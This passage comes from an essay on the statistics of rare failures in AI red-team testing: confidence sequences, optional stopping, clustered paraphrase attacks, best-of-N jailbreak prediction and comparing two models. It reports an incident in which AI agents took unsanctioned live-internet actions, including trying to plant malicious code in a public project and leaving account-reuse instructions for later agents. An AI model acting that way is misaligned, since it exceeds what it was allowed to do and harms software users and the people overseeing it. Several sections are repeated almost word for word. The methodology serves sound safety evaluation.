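is unbiased. The final event was bound to happen, so the formula leaves it out. To check it, multiply the estimate by the probability of each n and add up the results. Since (k − 1)/(n − 1) × C(n − 1, k − 1) equals C(n − 2, k − 2), the sum is p times the total probability of a test that stops one event earlier, and that total is 1. If the third success comes on trial 201, the estimate is 2/200, or 1.0%, instead of 1.5%.

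The formula needs at least two successful attacks. If testing stops after one, the only unbiased estimate is 100% if the first attack works and 0% otherwise, which is not useful.

Haldane wanted to control the precision of the estimate. *A Labour-saving Method of Sampling* (Haldane, 1945) points out that a count of 1,000 blood corpuscles might give 20% ± 1.3 points for a common type, which is needlessly precise, or 1% ± 0.31 points for a rare one, which is too imprecise. Testers who don't know the rate can't choose the right number of trials, n, in advance, but they can choose k, the number of events at which to stop. Stopping at about 100 events gives a standard error of a tenth of the rate, however rare the events are. *Asymptotically Optimum Estimation of a Probability in Inverse Binomial Sampling* (Mendo, 2010) describes guarantees on error relative to the rate for designs that stop at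 the third event or later. For small rates, stopping at the ninth event puts Haldane's estimate within a factor of two of the true rate about 96% of the time. That takes roughly 900 trials at a rate of 1% and 9,000 at 0.1%. If a model never fails, testing would never stop, so testers also need to set a maximum number of trials.

### An interval for the first success

Suppose the first success comes on trial 50. The exact method works as before, but uses the chance of a first success by trial 50 for the lower limit and the chance of 49 failed attacks for the upper one. The 95% limits solve

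1 − (1 − p_L)⁵⁰ = 0.025

(1 − p_U)⁴⁹ = 0.025

and the interval is 0.05% to 7.3%. If the tester had planned 50 trials in advance and seen one event, it would be 0.05% to 10.6%.

The lower limits agree because "at least one event in 50 trials" and "first event by trial 50" are the same outcome. The upper limits differ because the upper limit in the stopped test depends only on the 49 failed attacks. That test always ends with an event, so the event doesn't raise the limit.

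Someone who reads "one success in 50 attempts" but doesn't know why testing stopped can safely use the wider interval. It contains the narrower one, so its coverage is at least 95% under either plan. Testers can also set a maximum number of trials in advance. If they plan to stop at the first success or after 299 trials, whichever comes first, they can still claim a rate below 1% when all 299 trials pass without a success.

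### Checking until the result looks good

Stopping because the interval has become acceptable is more dangerous. Suppose a developer wants to claim a failure rate below 1% and recalculates the exact one-sided 95% bound after every trial. The bound drops below 1% after 299 clean trials. If an attack succeeds before then, the developer keeps testing, because the bound also drops below 1% with one successful attack in 473 trials, two in 628 or three in 773. The last column shows how often a model with a failure rate of exactly 1% has passed by each of these trial counts.

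| Trials | Events allowed | Chance of having passed |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 5.0% |
| 473 | 1 | 7.6% |
| 628 | 2 | 9.3% |
| 773 | 3 | 10.7% |

At any single planned sample size, this model would pass at most 5% of the time. But the developer gets several chances and needs to pass only once. With no limit on the number of trials, the model would be certain to pass eventually. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, note that the statistician Anscombe called this "sampling to a foregone conclusion" in 1954. They also cite a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking whether their results were significant.

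The problem also occurs when events are common. Pace and Salvan (2020), in *Likelihood, Replicability and Robbins' Confidence Sequences*, simulated 10,000 experiments at each of three success rates (50%, 70% and 90%) and tracked an ordinary 95% interval as the number of trials grew from 100 to 4,000. The interval missed the true rate at least once in 41% to 43% of the experiments.

### Intervals that hold at all times

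A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each trial. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) defines a 95% sequence as one with at least a 95% chance that all its intervals contain the true value. The testers can therefore stop after any trial, for any reason, and the interval they stop at still has at least 95% coverage.

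One such sequence goes back to Robbins (1970), in *Statistical Methods Related to the Law of the Iterated Logarithm*. For each candidate rate p, it compares two probabilities of the observed count. One assumes that the rate is p. The other averages over all rates from 0 to 1 with equal weight, which makes every count from 0 to n equally likely, with probability 1/(n + 1). Their ratio is

M = 1/(n + 1) ÷ [C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ]

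Ramdas and colleagues explain such ratios as bets. A gambler starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the rate is p, at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. M is the gambler's money after n trials. If p is the true rate, the money doesn't grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. The confidence sequence therefore excludes only the rates against which the gambler has at least $20.

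When no attack has succeeded, the binomial probability is just (1 − p)ⁿ. *A simple method for implementing Monte Carlo tests* (2016) gives the equation for this case, (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which has the solution

p = 1 − (0.05/(n + 1))^(1/n)

For 0 successes in 100 trials, the upper bound is 7.3%, compared with 3.0% for a one-sided bound with a fixed n. Getting it below 1% takes 984 clean trials instead of 299. The wider bound lets a developer continue testing after a success and still claim a bound later. A developer who would drop the claim at the first success can use the fixed-n bound instead, because it stays valid wherever a clean run ends.

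Much of the extra width comes from the equal weighting, under which the gambler starts by betting that half of all attacks will succeed. The testers can choose different weights before the test. Pace and Salvan stress that the guarantee holds for any weighting that gives every rate some weight, and a poor choice only makes the intervals wider. The table compares upper limits for equal weights and for weights from the Beta(1, 99) distribution used earlier as a prior.

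| 95% method | 0 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 3 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact two-sided, n fixed | 3.6% | 5.4% | 8.5% |
| Confidence sequence, equal weights | 7.3% | 9.5% | 13.0% |
| Confidence sequence, Beta(1, 99) weights | 3.6% | 6.0% | 10.8% |

The second weighting is clearly better for a model that probably fails about 1% of the time. The coverage doesn't depend on Beta(1, 99) here, so readers don't have to accept it as a prior.

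Some other confidence sequences are poorly suited to rare failures. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) samples a model's answers to a prompt until it can show that the rate of violations is above or below a tolerance. The width of its confidence interval depends only on the number of trials, so the interval is no narrower when the rate is near zero. After 100 trials with no violations, the upper bound is 17%, and getting it below 1% would take about 32,000 such trials.

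Testers who do keep checking their results benefit from a test that allows for repeated checks. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) simulated a leaderboard of six equally good language models and checked the ranking 200 times as results came in. Methods designed for a fixed sample made an error in 30% to 51% of runs, compared with 1.6% for a test that allows for repeated checks. With a single planned check, the fixed-sample methods made errors in less than 4% of runs, so the repeated checking caused the higher error rates.

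### Do Bayesian intervals escape the problem?

In one sense, stopping at the first success does not change a Bayesian estimate. The posterior depends only on the prior and the probability of the data, and the stopping rule changes that probability only by a constant factor, which cancels out. With a uniform prior, one success in 50 trials gives a 95% credible interval of 0.5% to 10.4% whether the tester planned 50 trials or stopped at the first success.

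This isn't true of every default prior. Jeffreys' rule, for example, produces a different prior for each design. For the same data, the resulting upper limit is about 9.0% if n was fixed and 7.2% if testing stopped at the first success.

Even with a prior that doesn't depend on the design, the protection holds only on average over the prior, like the coverage of any credible interval. De Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, distinguish this from accuracy at each true value, which repeated checking can destroy when the prior is only a convenient default. Suppose the developer starts from a uniform prior and stops as soon as the posterior probability of a rate below 1% reaches 95%. If models' true rates followed that prior, at least 95% of the models that pass would meet the target. But a model with a rate of exactly 1% passes by trial 772 in 10.8%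 of tests, about as often as under the exact bound.

Pace and Salvan show that Robbins' confidence sequence keeps a rate exactly when its posterior density is at least 5% of its prior density. The resulting interval always contains at least 95% of the posterior probability and also has the coverage guarantee at every true rate.

Bayesian early stopping is available for AI evaluations. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops testing when a credible interval becomes narrow enough. In nine settings, it cut the planned number of trials by 57% to 97% and hardly changed the overall scores. The lowest success rate in these settings was about 5%, so none involved rare events. In a separate simulation, nominal 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time.

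A width target that suits ordinary scores can also end a red-team test far too early. Pilditch's trials used 97% intervals and a target width of 5 percentage points, which 68 clean trials are enough to reach in a simple model with a uniform prior. As a sensible precaution, the tool multiplies the width by five whenever the estimated rate is below 1%. The interval then has to shrink to 1 point, which would take 348 clean trials in the same model. Someone who needs a bound of 0.1% still has to set a much stricter target.

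### Many harm categories

Testing many harm categories also makes it more likely that at least one upper bound will be too low. Suppose a red team runs 100 trials in each of 20 categories, and every category has a true failure rate of 3%. Each category has a 4.8% chance of showing no failures, which would give it an upper bound of 2.95%, just below the true rate. The chance that this happens in at least one of the 20 categories is 62%, and a developer is most likely to mention the category with the fewest failures.

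The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error among the categories. The chance that at least one bound is wrong can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so 20 bounds with an error of 0.25% each have a joint error of at most 5%. For a category with 0 events in 100 trials, the bound becomes

1 − 0.0025^(1/100) = 5.8%

instead of 3.0%. The correction works even if the results in different categories are related, and assuming independence would improve the bound by only about 0.02 points. It also covers a developer who picks out the best categories after seeing the results. The cost grows slowly, because 100 categories would raise the bound only to 7.3%.

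The developer doesn't need the correction if it decides in advance to report only the highest of the 20 ordinary bounds, as a limit on the worst category's failure rate. The chance of error is still at most 5%, because the limit can be wrong only if the worst category's own bound is too low, and that happens at most 5% of the time. So if testing finds no failures in any of the 20 categories, the developer can say that none has a failure rate above 3.0%. The 5.8% figure applies when the developer commits to giving a separate bound for each category, whatever the counts.

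Combining the categories, with no failures in 2,000 trials, would lower the upper bound on the failure rate to 0.15%. But that bound applies only to the average across categories, and the average is also 0.15% if one category fails 3% of the time and the other 19 never fail.

The correction should also be applied when a category looks unusually bad. If all 20 categories have a failure rate of 1%, there is a 31% chance that at least one of them shows four or more events in 100 trials. The ordinary exact interval for four events starts at 1.1%, so the category appears to be worse than 1%. With the Bonferroni correction, the interval starts at 0.5% and includes 1%. The developer should run fresh trials in that category before concluding that it has a higher failure rate than the others.

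Testers who want 20 separate bounds and the freedom to stop at any time can apply the correction to a confidence sequence. With equal weights, a category with 0 events in 100 trials then has an upper bound of 10.1%.

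## What if the attempts are not independent?

The 19 unsanctioned actions included an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project. They occurred in 10 of the 122 runs, so 8.2% of runs had at least one. Dividing 19 by 122 instead gives the average number of unsanctioned actions per run, which could exceed 1 and so is not a probability.

That share still mixes very different models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run out of 35, and the other five models took none in 44 runs combined. If the Mythos 5 runs were independent, the exact interval for its rate would be 10% to 36%.

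But they were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. AISI writes that the 19 cases "were not separate incidents" and came mainly from one agent's sustained activity. Kaur counts a repetition as independent only if the procedure restarts from the beginning, with a different operator or random seed and no shared state. These runs did not meet that condition, so nobody can calculate a reliable interval from 9 in 43 alone. The institute says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other contexts.

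### The cost of dependence

When clusters have equal size and the same correlation, a simple formula shows how much information the dependence removes. The number of events in a cluster of m trials has a variance of mp(1 − p) if the trials are independent. Correlation adds ρp(1 − p) for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of trials, so the total becomes

mp(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would estimate the rate with the same precision.

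Suppose a red team writes 20 templates, paraphrases each one 25 times and sees no successful attack. With ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1, or 3.4, so the 500 trials are equivalent to about 147 independent ones. The table gives one-sided 95% upper bounds, calculated from the effective sample size, for this design and two other ways of allocating the same 500 trials.

| 500 trials, no events | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
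|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 templates, 25 paraphrases each | 0.6% | 2.0% | 7.5% | 13.9% |
| 100 templates, 5 paraphrases each | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| 500 templates, used once each | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

The tester can't estimate ρ from the clean run, because that requires seeing whether successful attacks tend to occur in the same clusters, and there were no successful attacks. The same data therefore give either 0.6% or 13.9%, depending on the value of ρ the tester assumes.

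The 13.9% bound avoids this assumption. It comes from 20 templates that never worked, so it limits the chance that a new template works at least once in 25 paraphrases. The chance that a single paraphrase works can't be higher than that, so the bound also holds for the rate per paraphrase whatever ρ is, provided that the templates are independent draws from the population of interest. Getting a bound below 13.9% without assuming a value for ρ requires more templates, because more paraphrases don't help.

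A tester could also use a value of ρ from an earlier test in which some attacks succeeded. This is reasonable if the attacks and models are similar, but the report should state the value and its source.

Nearly all the intervals so far assume that the trials are independent. Red-team trials often aren't, because reusing an attack takes less work than inventing a new one. A tester may sample many responses to one prompt, or write one attack template and have a language model paraphrase it 25 times. An attacker who finds a weakness will also keep working on it. In all these cases, an attack is more likely to succeed if a related one has just succeeded.

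Statisticians call a group of related trials a cluster, and describe the dependence within it by a correlation, ρ. It is 0 if the trials are independent and 1 if all trials in a cluster always have the same outcome. For rare failures, ρ has a simple interpretation. Once one attack in a cluster has succeeded, the chance that another one in the same cluster succeeds is

p + ρ(1 − p)

where p is the overall failure rate. If p is 1% and ρ is 0.1, this chance is 10.9%. A correlation of 0.1 sounds negligible, but it makes a paraphrase of a successful attack eleven times as likely to work as an average attack.

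### Three rates from the same test

A red team that samples several responses per prompt can estimate the failure rate per response, the share of prompts that elicit a harmful response, or the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds. The table compares two invented models that both give a harmful response 1% of the time.

| | Every prompt works 1% of the time | 1 prompt in 100 always works |
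|---|---|---|
| Chance that one response is harmful | 1% | 1% |
| Chance that a prompt works within 10 attempts | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that a prompt works within 100 attempts | 63% | 1% |

The rate per response matters most to an operator whose users ask once. If the operator expects attackers to retry, the chance of success within N attempts matters most. A rate per prompt means little unless the tester also states the number of responses per prompt.

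The Claude 2 model card reports 4 flagged prompts out of 328, with five responses per prompt. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, the exact interval for 4 in 328 describes the chance of at least one harmful response in five. The number of harmful responses could then be anything from 4 to 20 out of 1,640, or 0.2% to 1.2%. Kaur points out that, for one flagged prompt, the card describes the attack as working in about half of the sampled responses. This is far above the average rate, so the five responses were not independent.

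Sometimes even whole runs are not independent. The UK AI Security Institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, and its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took on the live internet, including an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project. Dividing 19 by 122 gives the average number of actions per run, which is not a probability because it could exceed 1. The 19 actions occurred in 10 runs, so 8.2% of runs had an unsanctioned action.

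That share still combines models with very different results. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the unsanctioned actions, spread over 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models took none in 44 runs. If the Mythos 5 runs were independent, the exact interval for its rate would be 10% to 36%.

The runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. AISI writes that the 19 cases "were not separate incidents" and came mainly from one agent's sustained activity. Kaur requires an independent repetition to start the procedure again from the beginning, with a different operator or random seed and no shared state. These runs did not meet that requirement, so nobody can calculate a reliable interval from 9 in 43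 alone. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other contexts.

### The cost of dependence

When clusters have equal size and the same correlation, a simple formula shows how much information the dependence removes. The number of events in a cluster of m trials has a variance of mp(1 − p) if the trials are independent. Correlation adds ρp(1 − p) for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of trials, so the total becomes

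mp(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would estimate the rate with the same precision.

Suppose a red team writes 20 templates, paraphrases each one 25 times and sees no successful attack in the 500 trials. With ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so the effective sample size is about 147. The table uses the effective sample size to calculate one-sided 95% upper bounds for this design and for two other ways of dividing 500 trials among templates.

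| 500 trials, no events | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 templates, 25 paraphrases each | 0.6% | 2.0% | 7.5% | 13.9% |
| 100 templates, 5 paraphrases each | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| 500 templates, used once each | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

The tester cannot estimate ρ from the clean run, because that requires seeing whether successful attacks tend to occur in the same clusters, and the run had no successful attacks. The 0.6% and the 13.9% therefore come from the same data, and choosing between them requires an assumption about ρ.

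Testers can avoid this assumption by using the 13.9% bound. It comes from 20 templates that never worked, so it limits the chance that a new template works at least once in 25 paraphrases. The chance that any one paraphrase works can't be higher than that, so the bound also holds for the rate per paraphrase whatever ρ is, as long as the templates are independent draws from the population of interest. Testers who want a smaller upper bound without assuming a value for ρ have to write more templates, because additional paraphrases don't help.

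A tester could also use a value of ρ from an earlier test in which some attacks succeeded. This is reasonable if the attacks and models are similar, but the tester should publish the value and its source.

### When one template always works

Now suppose one of the 20 templates succeeds with all 25 paraphrases and the other 19 never succeed. The overall rate is 25 in 500, or 5%.

| Method | 95% interval |
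|---|---|
| Exact interval for 25 in 500 paraphrases | 3.3% to 7.3% |
| t-interval on the 20 template rates | −5.5% to 15.5% |
| Exact interval for 1 in 20 templates | 0.1% to 24.9% |

The pooled interval is much too narrow. If 10% of all templates always worked, a sample of 20 would have a 39% chance of containing at most one working template. If only 1% did, the sample would have an 18% chance of containing at least one. A tester who pools the paraphrases would reject both rates. Pooling five random seeds on each of 1,000 prompts as 5,000 trials can also make the interval too narrow.

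The t-interval correctly treats the template as the unit, but with a single event its upper limit is again too low. It excludes a rate of 20%, even though 6.9% of tests at that rate would find at most one working template in 20, well above the intended 2.5%. Of the three intervals, a tester can defend only the exact interval for 1 in 20 here. It is very wide because the red team tried only 20 different templates.

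Counting templates works less well when a template succeeds with only some of its paraphrases, because a template that succeeds 3 times out of 25 counts the same as one that succeeds every time. Clustered standard errors and the beta-binomial model both use the full count of successes for each template.

### Clustered standard errors

Clustered standard errors, which Miller recommends for related questions, keep the familiar average and change only the estimate of its uncertainty. With k_c events among the m_c trials of cluster c, and an overall observed rate of p̂, the standard error is

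(1/n) × √(sum over clusters of (k_c − m_c p̂)²)

If successes are concentrated in a few clusters, the differences in brackets are large. In the example with one successful template, the clustered standard error is 4.9 percentage points, five times the ordinary one.

Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) used this method in *EU-Agent-Bench* to measure how often AI agents stay within EU law when ordinary requests could lead them to break it. They wrote 60 requests by hand and had a language model produce nine variations of each, changing only names, numbers and minor wording. Each tested model answered all 600 requests ten times. They averaged the ten answers to get one score per request, then treated the ten versions of each original request as a cluster.

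For Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, the average share of legal answers was 52.7%. The ordinary 95% interval was 49.5% to 55.9%, while the clustered interval was 44.5% to 60.8%, about two and a half times as wide. The design effect was about 6.5, so the 600 requests gave roughly as much information as 92 independent ones. Treating all 6,000 answers as independent would have given a margin of 1.3 points instead of 8.

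The same calculation for the other models gives correlations of roughly 0.6 to 0.9 between the scores of related requests. (Gemini 2.5 Flash is an exception because the published table lists the same interval twice, probably by mistake.) These figures come from legality rates between 38% and 55%, so they may not apply to rare jailbreaks, but they suggest that assuming a correlation of 0.1 could be very optimistic for close paraphrases.

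Clustered standard errors don't solve the problem of rare events. If no attack succeeds, every k_c is zero and so is p̂, and the interval is again 0% to 0%. A single success in 500 trials helps little because it can't show whether successes cluster. With 20 templates, the clustered standard error is then slightly smaller than the ordinary one. The clustered standard error also falls to zero if every template works exactly once, just as the width of the t-interval does when every run has the same rate.

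### Modelling the clusters

The beta-binomial model gives every cluster its own failure rate, θ, and assumes that these rates follow a beta distribution with parameters α and β. Within a cluster, the trials are independent once θ is fixed. The average rate is α/(α + β), and the correlation is

ρ = 1/(α + β + 1)

If α + β is large, all clusters have nearly the same rate and ρ is small. If α + β is close to zero, nearly every cluster either always fails or never does.

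Bowyer and colleagues tested this model in a simulation with clustered questions. They drew an overall success rate uniformly between 0 and 1 and α + β from an exponential distribution with mean 1, then generated a rate for each cluster and answers to its questions. Half of the datasets therefore had a correlation above 0.59. For the Bayesian analysis, they drew many pairs of values from the same two distributions, weighted each pair by how well it explained the counts, and took the middle 95% of the resulting rates.

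This was the only method with the right coverage at all sample sizes. With little data, the ordinary and clustered intervals based on the central limit theorem had the wrong coverage, as did the Wilson and exact intervals, which ignore the clusters. But as in the main simulation, the priors matched the distributions that generated the data, and few of the true rates were near 1%.

A prior for α + β lets the Bayesian method give an answer even when every attempt fails, but the tester can't use those data to correct the prior. With the priors from this simulation, 20 templates with 25 failed paraphrases each give a 95% upper bound of about 8%. A tester whose prior favoured weaker correlations would get a smaller upper bound from the same 500 failures.

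Kaur also recommends the beta-binomial model or a related regression method. Kaur objects to putting an effective sample size into the exact interval, which applies to a whole number of independent trials. The effective sample size here, 147.1, is neither a whole number nor a count of real trials. Kaur wants testers to publish the exact interval for the original counts alongside an interval that models the clusters.

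Survey statisticians use the shortcut, which Korn and Graubard proposed in 1998 for survey proportions with few positive answers. Survey answers can be correlated too, since people who live in the same area tend to give similar ones. The effective count and sample size can be fractions because the beta distribution accepts any positive parameters. The calculation gives a sensible answer for the template that always works, where ρ is 1, the effective sample size is 20 and the effective count is 1.

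Kaur is right that the shortcut loses the exact interval's guarantee, but its upper bound isn't too low in the clean-run example if ρ is 0.1. The shortcut gives a bound of 2.0%, and the beta-binomial model gives 1.2%. Even the least favourable mix of templates with that correlation, in which a few work about 12% of the time and the rest never do, gives only 1.7%. Not knowing ρ is a much bigger problem, since the shortcut's bound rises to 7.5% if ρ is 0.5.

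### Predicting success over many attempts

Per-prompt counts can also help predict whether a persistent attacker will succeed. The obvious method is to estimate each prompt's success rate from n attempts and use it to calculate the chance of at least one success in N attempts. This overestimates the model's safety, because the estimated rate is zero for every prompt with no successes. A prompt that works 0.5% of the time has a 61% chance of never working in 100 attempts, but a 99% chance of working at least once in 1,000.

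Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, propose a method called SABER that uses the beta-binomial model instead. They attack each prompt n times and choose the α and β that best explain the counts. Averaging (1 − θ)ᴺ over the beta distribution gives the share of prompts that still haven't worked after N attempts, which for large N is approximately

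Γ(α + β)/Γ(β) × N^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. The preferred version of SABER starts from the share that hadn't worked after n attempts and multiplies it by (n/N)^α. If 40% of prompts haven't worked after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, about 16% will remain after 1,000.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 harmful requests with three attack methods, two models and two judges. Using 100 attempts per request, SABER predicted the share of requests that would work within 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for the obvious method. Its largest error was predicting 82.5% when the measured share was 88.6%. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Random changes to letters and capitals worked less often on the first try than a trained attack generator, but overtook it by the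 fifteenth.

The model also fits the Claude Opus 4.6 figures, where the success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt but only 78.6% after 200 attempts. The fitted beta distribution has α of about 0.29 and β of about 1.35. It predicts a 59% chance of success within 20 attempts, compared with the 98% calculated for independent attempts with a shared rate. Two parameters can easily fit two numbers, so this doesn't confirm the model. The model also assumes that attempts on the same target are independent, which wouldn't hold for an adaptive attacker.

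These tests provide little evidence of SABER's accuracy on rare failures, because in every case at least 72% of requests worked within 1,000 attempts. The basic model also implies that every prompt will work eventually. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a share π of prompts never works, so that the success rate levels off at 1 − π. But 100 failed attempts aren't enough to distinguish a prompt that never works from one that works once in 10,000 attempts. If no prompt has worked, the best-fitting average rate is zero, so SABER predicts that none ever will.

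A tester can still calculate an upper bound in that case. Suppose that none of 159 randomly chosen prompts works in 100 attempts each. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the share of prompts that work within 100 attempts is 1.9%. If attempts on the same prompt are independent, the bound for 1,000 attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.0187)¹⁰, or 17%, however the rates vary between prompts. The 17% bound is much weaker than the 1.9% bound, but it doesn't require the rates to follow a beta distribution.

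## Is the t-test reliable for comparing two models?

Developers often want to know whether a new model is safer than the old one. If both models face the same attacks, settings and judge, developers can compare their failure rates. They usually do this with a two-sample t-test, which divides the difference between the two observed rates by its standard error. For rare failures, the test's reliability depends mostly on how the testers divide the trials between the models.

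### Two versions of the test

Suppose models A and B have n_A and n_B trials, observed failure rates x̄_A and x̄_B, and sample variances s_A² and s_B². The pooled t-test assumes that both models have the same true variance and estimates it from all the trials together:

s² = ((n_A − 1)s_A² + (n_B − 1)s_B²) / (n_A + n_B − 2)

t = (x̄_A − x̄_B) / (s × √(1/n_A + 1/n_B))

Welch's t-test keeps the two variances separate:

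t = (x̄_A − x̄_B) / √(s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B)

A t-table then gives the p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two models had the same failure rate. Testers usually call a difference significant if the p-value is below 0.05, so a good test should find a significant difference between equally safe models at most 5% of the time.

Many statisticians prefer Welch's test because it doesn't assume equal variances. Miller uses the same standard error, with the normal multiple of 1.96, to compare two models whose developers publish their results separately.

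### With equal groups the test is cautious

If both models have the same number of trials, the two formulas give the same t. When each model has a true failure rate of 1% and gets 100 trials, the test wrongly finds a difference in only 1.4% of comparisons. At the same rate and sample size, the t-interval for a single model misses the true rate 37% of the time.

The difference comes from skewness. Each count has a long tail towards high values, but when the two counts have the same distribution, the tails cancel and the distribution of the gap between them is symmetric around zero. Runs with no failures are also less of a problem. If neither model fails, the gap and its standard error are both zero, so t is undefined and the tester has no difference to report. If only one model has no failures, the other needs at least four for a significant result.

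When both models fail 3% of the time, the t-test wrongly finds a difference 4.5% of the time, close to the intended 5%. Its main weakness with groups of equal size is that it misses real differences. If one model fails 1% of the time and the other 3%, a comparison with 100 trials per model detects the difference only 14% of the time.

A confidence interval for the difference between the two failure rates is less reliable than the test, because the skewness cancels only when the rates are about equal. If the true rates are 0.1% and 1%, neither model fails in 33% of such comparisons. The interval is then 0 to 0, which excludes the true difference of 0.9 percentage points.

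### With unequal groups Welch's test can fail badly

Developers often have a long record for the old model and only a short test of the new one. Suppose the old model has 1,000 trials, the new one has 50, and both have a failure rate of 1%. In 60% of such tests, the new model has no failures. Its estimated variance is then zero, so Welch's formula treats its failure rate as known to be exactly 0%. The only remaining uncertainty comes from the old model, and four failures in its 1,000 trials are enough to make the difference significant.

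In a typical result, the old model fails 10 of 1,000 trials and the new model fails 0 of 50. A model identical to the old one would pass all 50 trials more often than not, so this is weak evidence that the new model is safer. But Welch's t-test gives t = 3.2 and a p-value of 0.0015, which would normally count as strong evidence. The table shows how often three tests find a difference when there is none. Fisher's exact test, explained below, works directly from the probabilities of the counts.

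| Trials per model, both failing 1% of the time | Welch's t-test | Pooled t-test | Fisher's exact test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 0.04% |
| 1,000 and 50 | 60% | 4.9% | 1.8% |

Doubling the new model's trials to 100 still leaves Welch's test with an error rate of 36%.

The pooled test avoids the collapse because the old model's failures keep the shared variance above zero. Its assumption of equal variances is also reasonable here, because the variance of zeros and ones depends only on the failure rate, so two models with the same rate have the same variance.

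However, almost all of the pooled test's errors in this example make the new model look worse than the old one. A two-sided 5% test should make that error only 2.5% of the time, but the pooled test makes it almost twice as often. The test also can't easily show an improvement. When the new model has no failures in 50 trials, the test finds it significantly safer only if the old model failed in more than about 7% of its trials.

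### No failures against five

The choice of method can also matter with equal groups. Suppose model A has no failures in 100 trials and model B has five.

| Method | Result for 0 in 100 against 5 in 100 |
|---|---|
| t-test, pooled or Welch | p-value 0.024 |
| Barnard's test | p-value about 0.03 |
| Boschloo's test | p-value about 0.04 |
| Fisher's exact test | p-value 0.059 |
| Newcombe's interval | B's rate is 0.3 to 11.2 points higher |
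| Bayesian, uniform priors | B's rate is 0.5 to 10.4 points higher |

Only Fisher's test gives a result that is not significant at the 5% level. Disagreements like this are common. *Elucidating the Foundations of Statistical Inference with 2 x 2 Tables* (Choi, Blume and Dupont, 2015) compares 1 success in 10 with 5 in 10 and reports p-values from 0.049 to 0.143, depending on the method.

**Fisher's exact test** starts from the total of five failures. If the models have the same failure rate, any five of the 200 trials are equally likely to be the ones that failed. The probability that k_A of k failures belong to model A is therefore

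C(n_A, k_A) × C(n_B, k − k_A) / C(n_A + n_B, k)

The chance that all five belong to B is 2.97%, and doubling it to include the opposite result gives 5.9%. Taking the total as given, which is called conditioning, removes the shared failure rate from the formula, so the tester doesn't have to know or estimate it.

Conditioning also leaves very few possible results. With 100 trials per model, five failures can be split between the two models in only six ways, which give just three two-sided p-values: 0.059, 0.37 and 1. None is below 0.05, so the test can't find a significant difference with five failures in total. With six, it can do so only if all six come from the same model. This is why Fisher's test is so conservative for rare events, with an error rate of 0.04% in the table above instead of 5%.

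*Do Baseline P-Values Follow a Uniform Distribution in Randomised Trials?* (2013) shows the same effect in a simulation. It compares two groups of ten, both with a true rate of 50%, and repeats the comparison 10,000 times. Ideal p-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, but Fisher's test produces only a few distinct values.

**Barnard's test** fixes the number of trials for each model but lets the total number of failures vary. For each possible shared failure rate, it adds up the probabilities of all results at least as extreme as the observed one. The p-value is the highest of these sums. In this example, the sum is 1.9% at a shared rate of 2.5%, the average of the two observed rates. The p-value is higher because the sum is larger at shared rates near one half, which are hardly credible for these models. **Boschloo's test** works the same way but uses Fisher's p-value to decide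 which results are more extreme. It keeps the error rate at or below 5% and never gives a higher p-value than Fisher's test.

### Should the total be fixed?

Statisticians have argued about conditioning for more than 70 years. Choi and colleagues describe one view, that Fisher's test is appropriate only when the design fixes both the group sizes and the total number of events, as when a study continues until it reaches a set total. Barnard argued for two separate binomial distributions whenever the groups come from populations with their own rates. A typical red-team comparison fits Barnard's description, because testers choose the number of attacks and the number of failures depends on the models.

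Supporters of conditioning reply that the total alone gives almost no information about which model is safer, so treating it as fixed loses little. *Conditional and Unconditional Tests (and Sample Size) Based on Multiple Comparisons* (2015) puts the loss of information at up to 26%, while Choi and colleagues find that there is often virtually none. They instead blame the small number of possible results, which affects conditional tests most, and recommend methods that are less sensitive to it, such as likelihood ratios, posterior probabilities and mid-P values.

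For red-teamers, Boschloo's test is a good compromise, because it keeps the guarantee of Fisher's test and detects more real differences. They should choose a method before they see the counts, because a developer who can pick between p-values of 0.024 and 0.059 afterwards can report whichever conclusion it prefers.

### How large is the difference?

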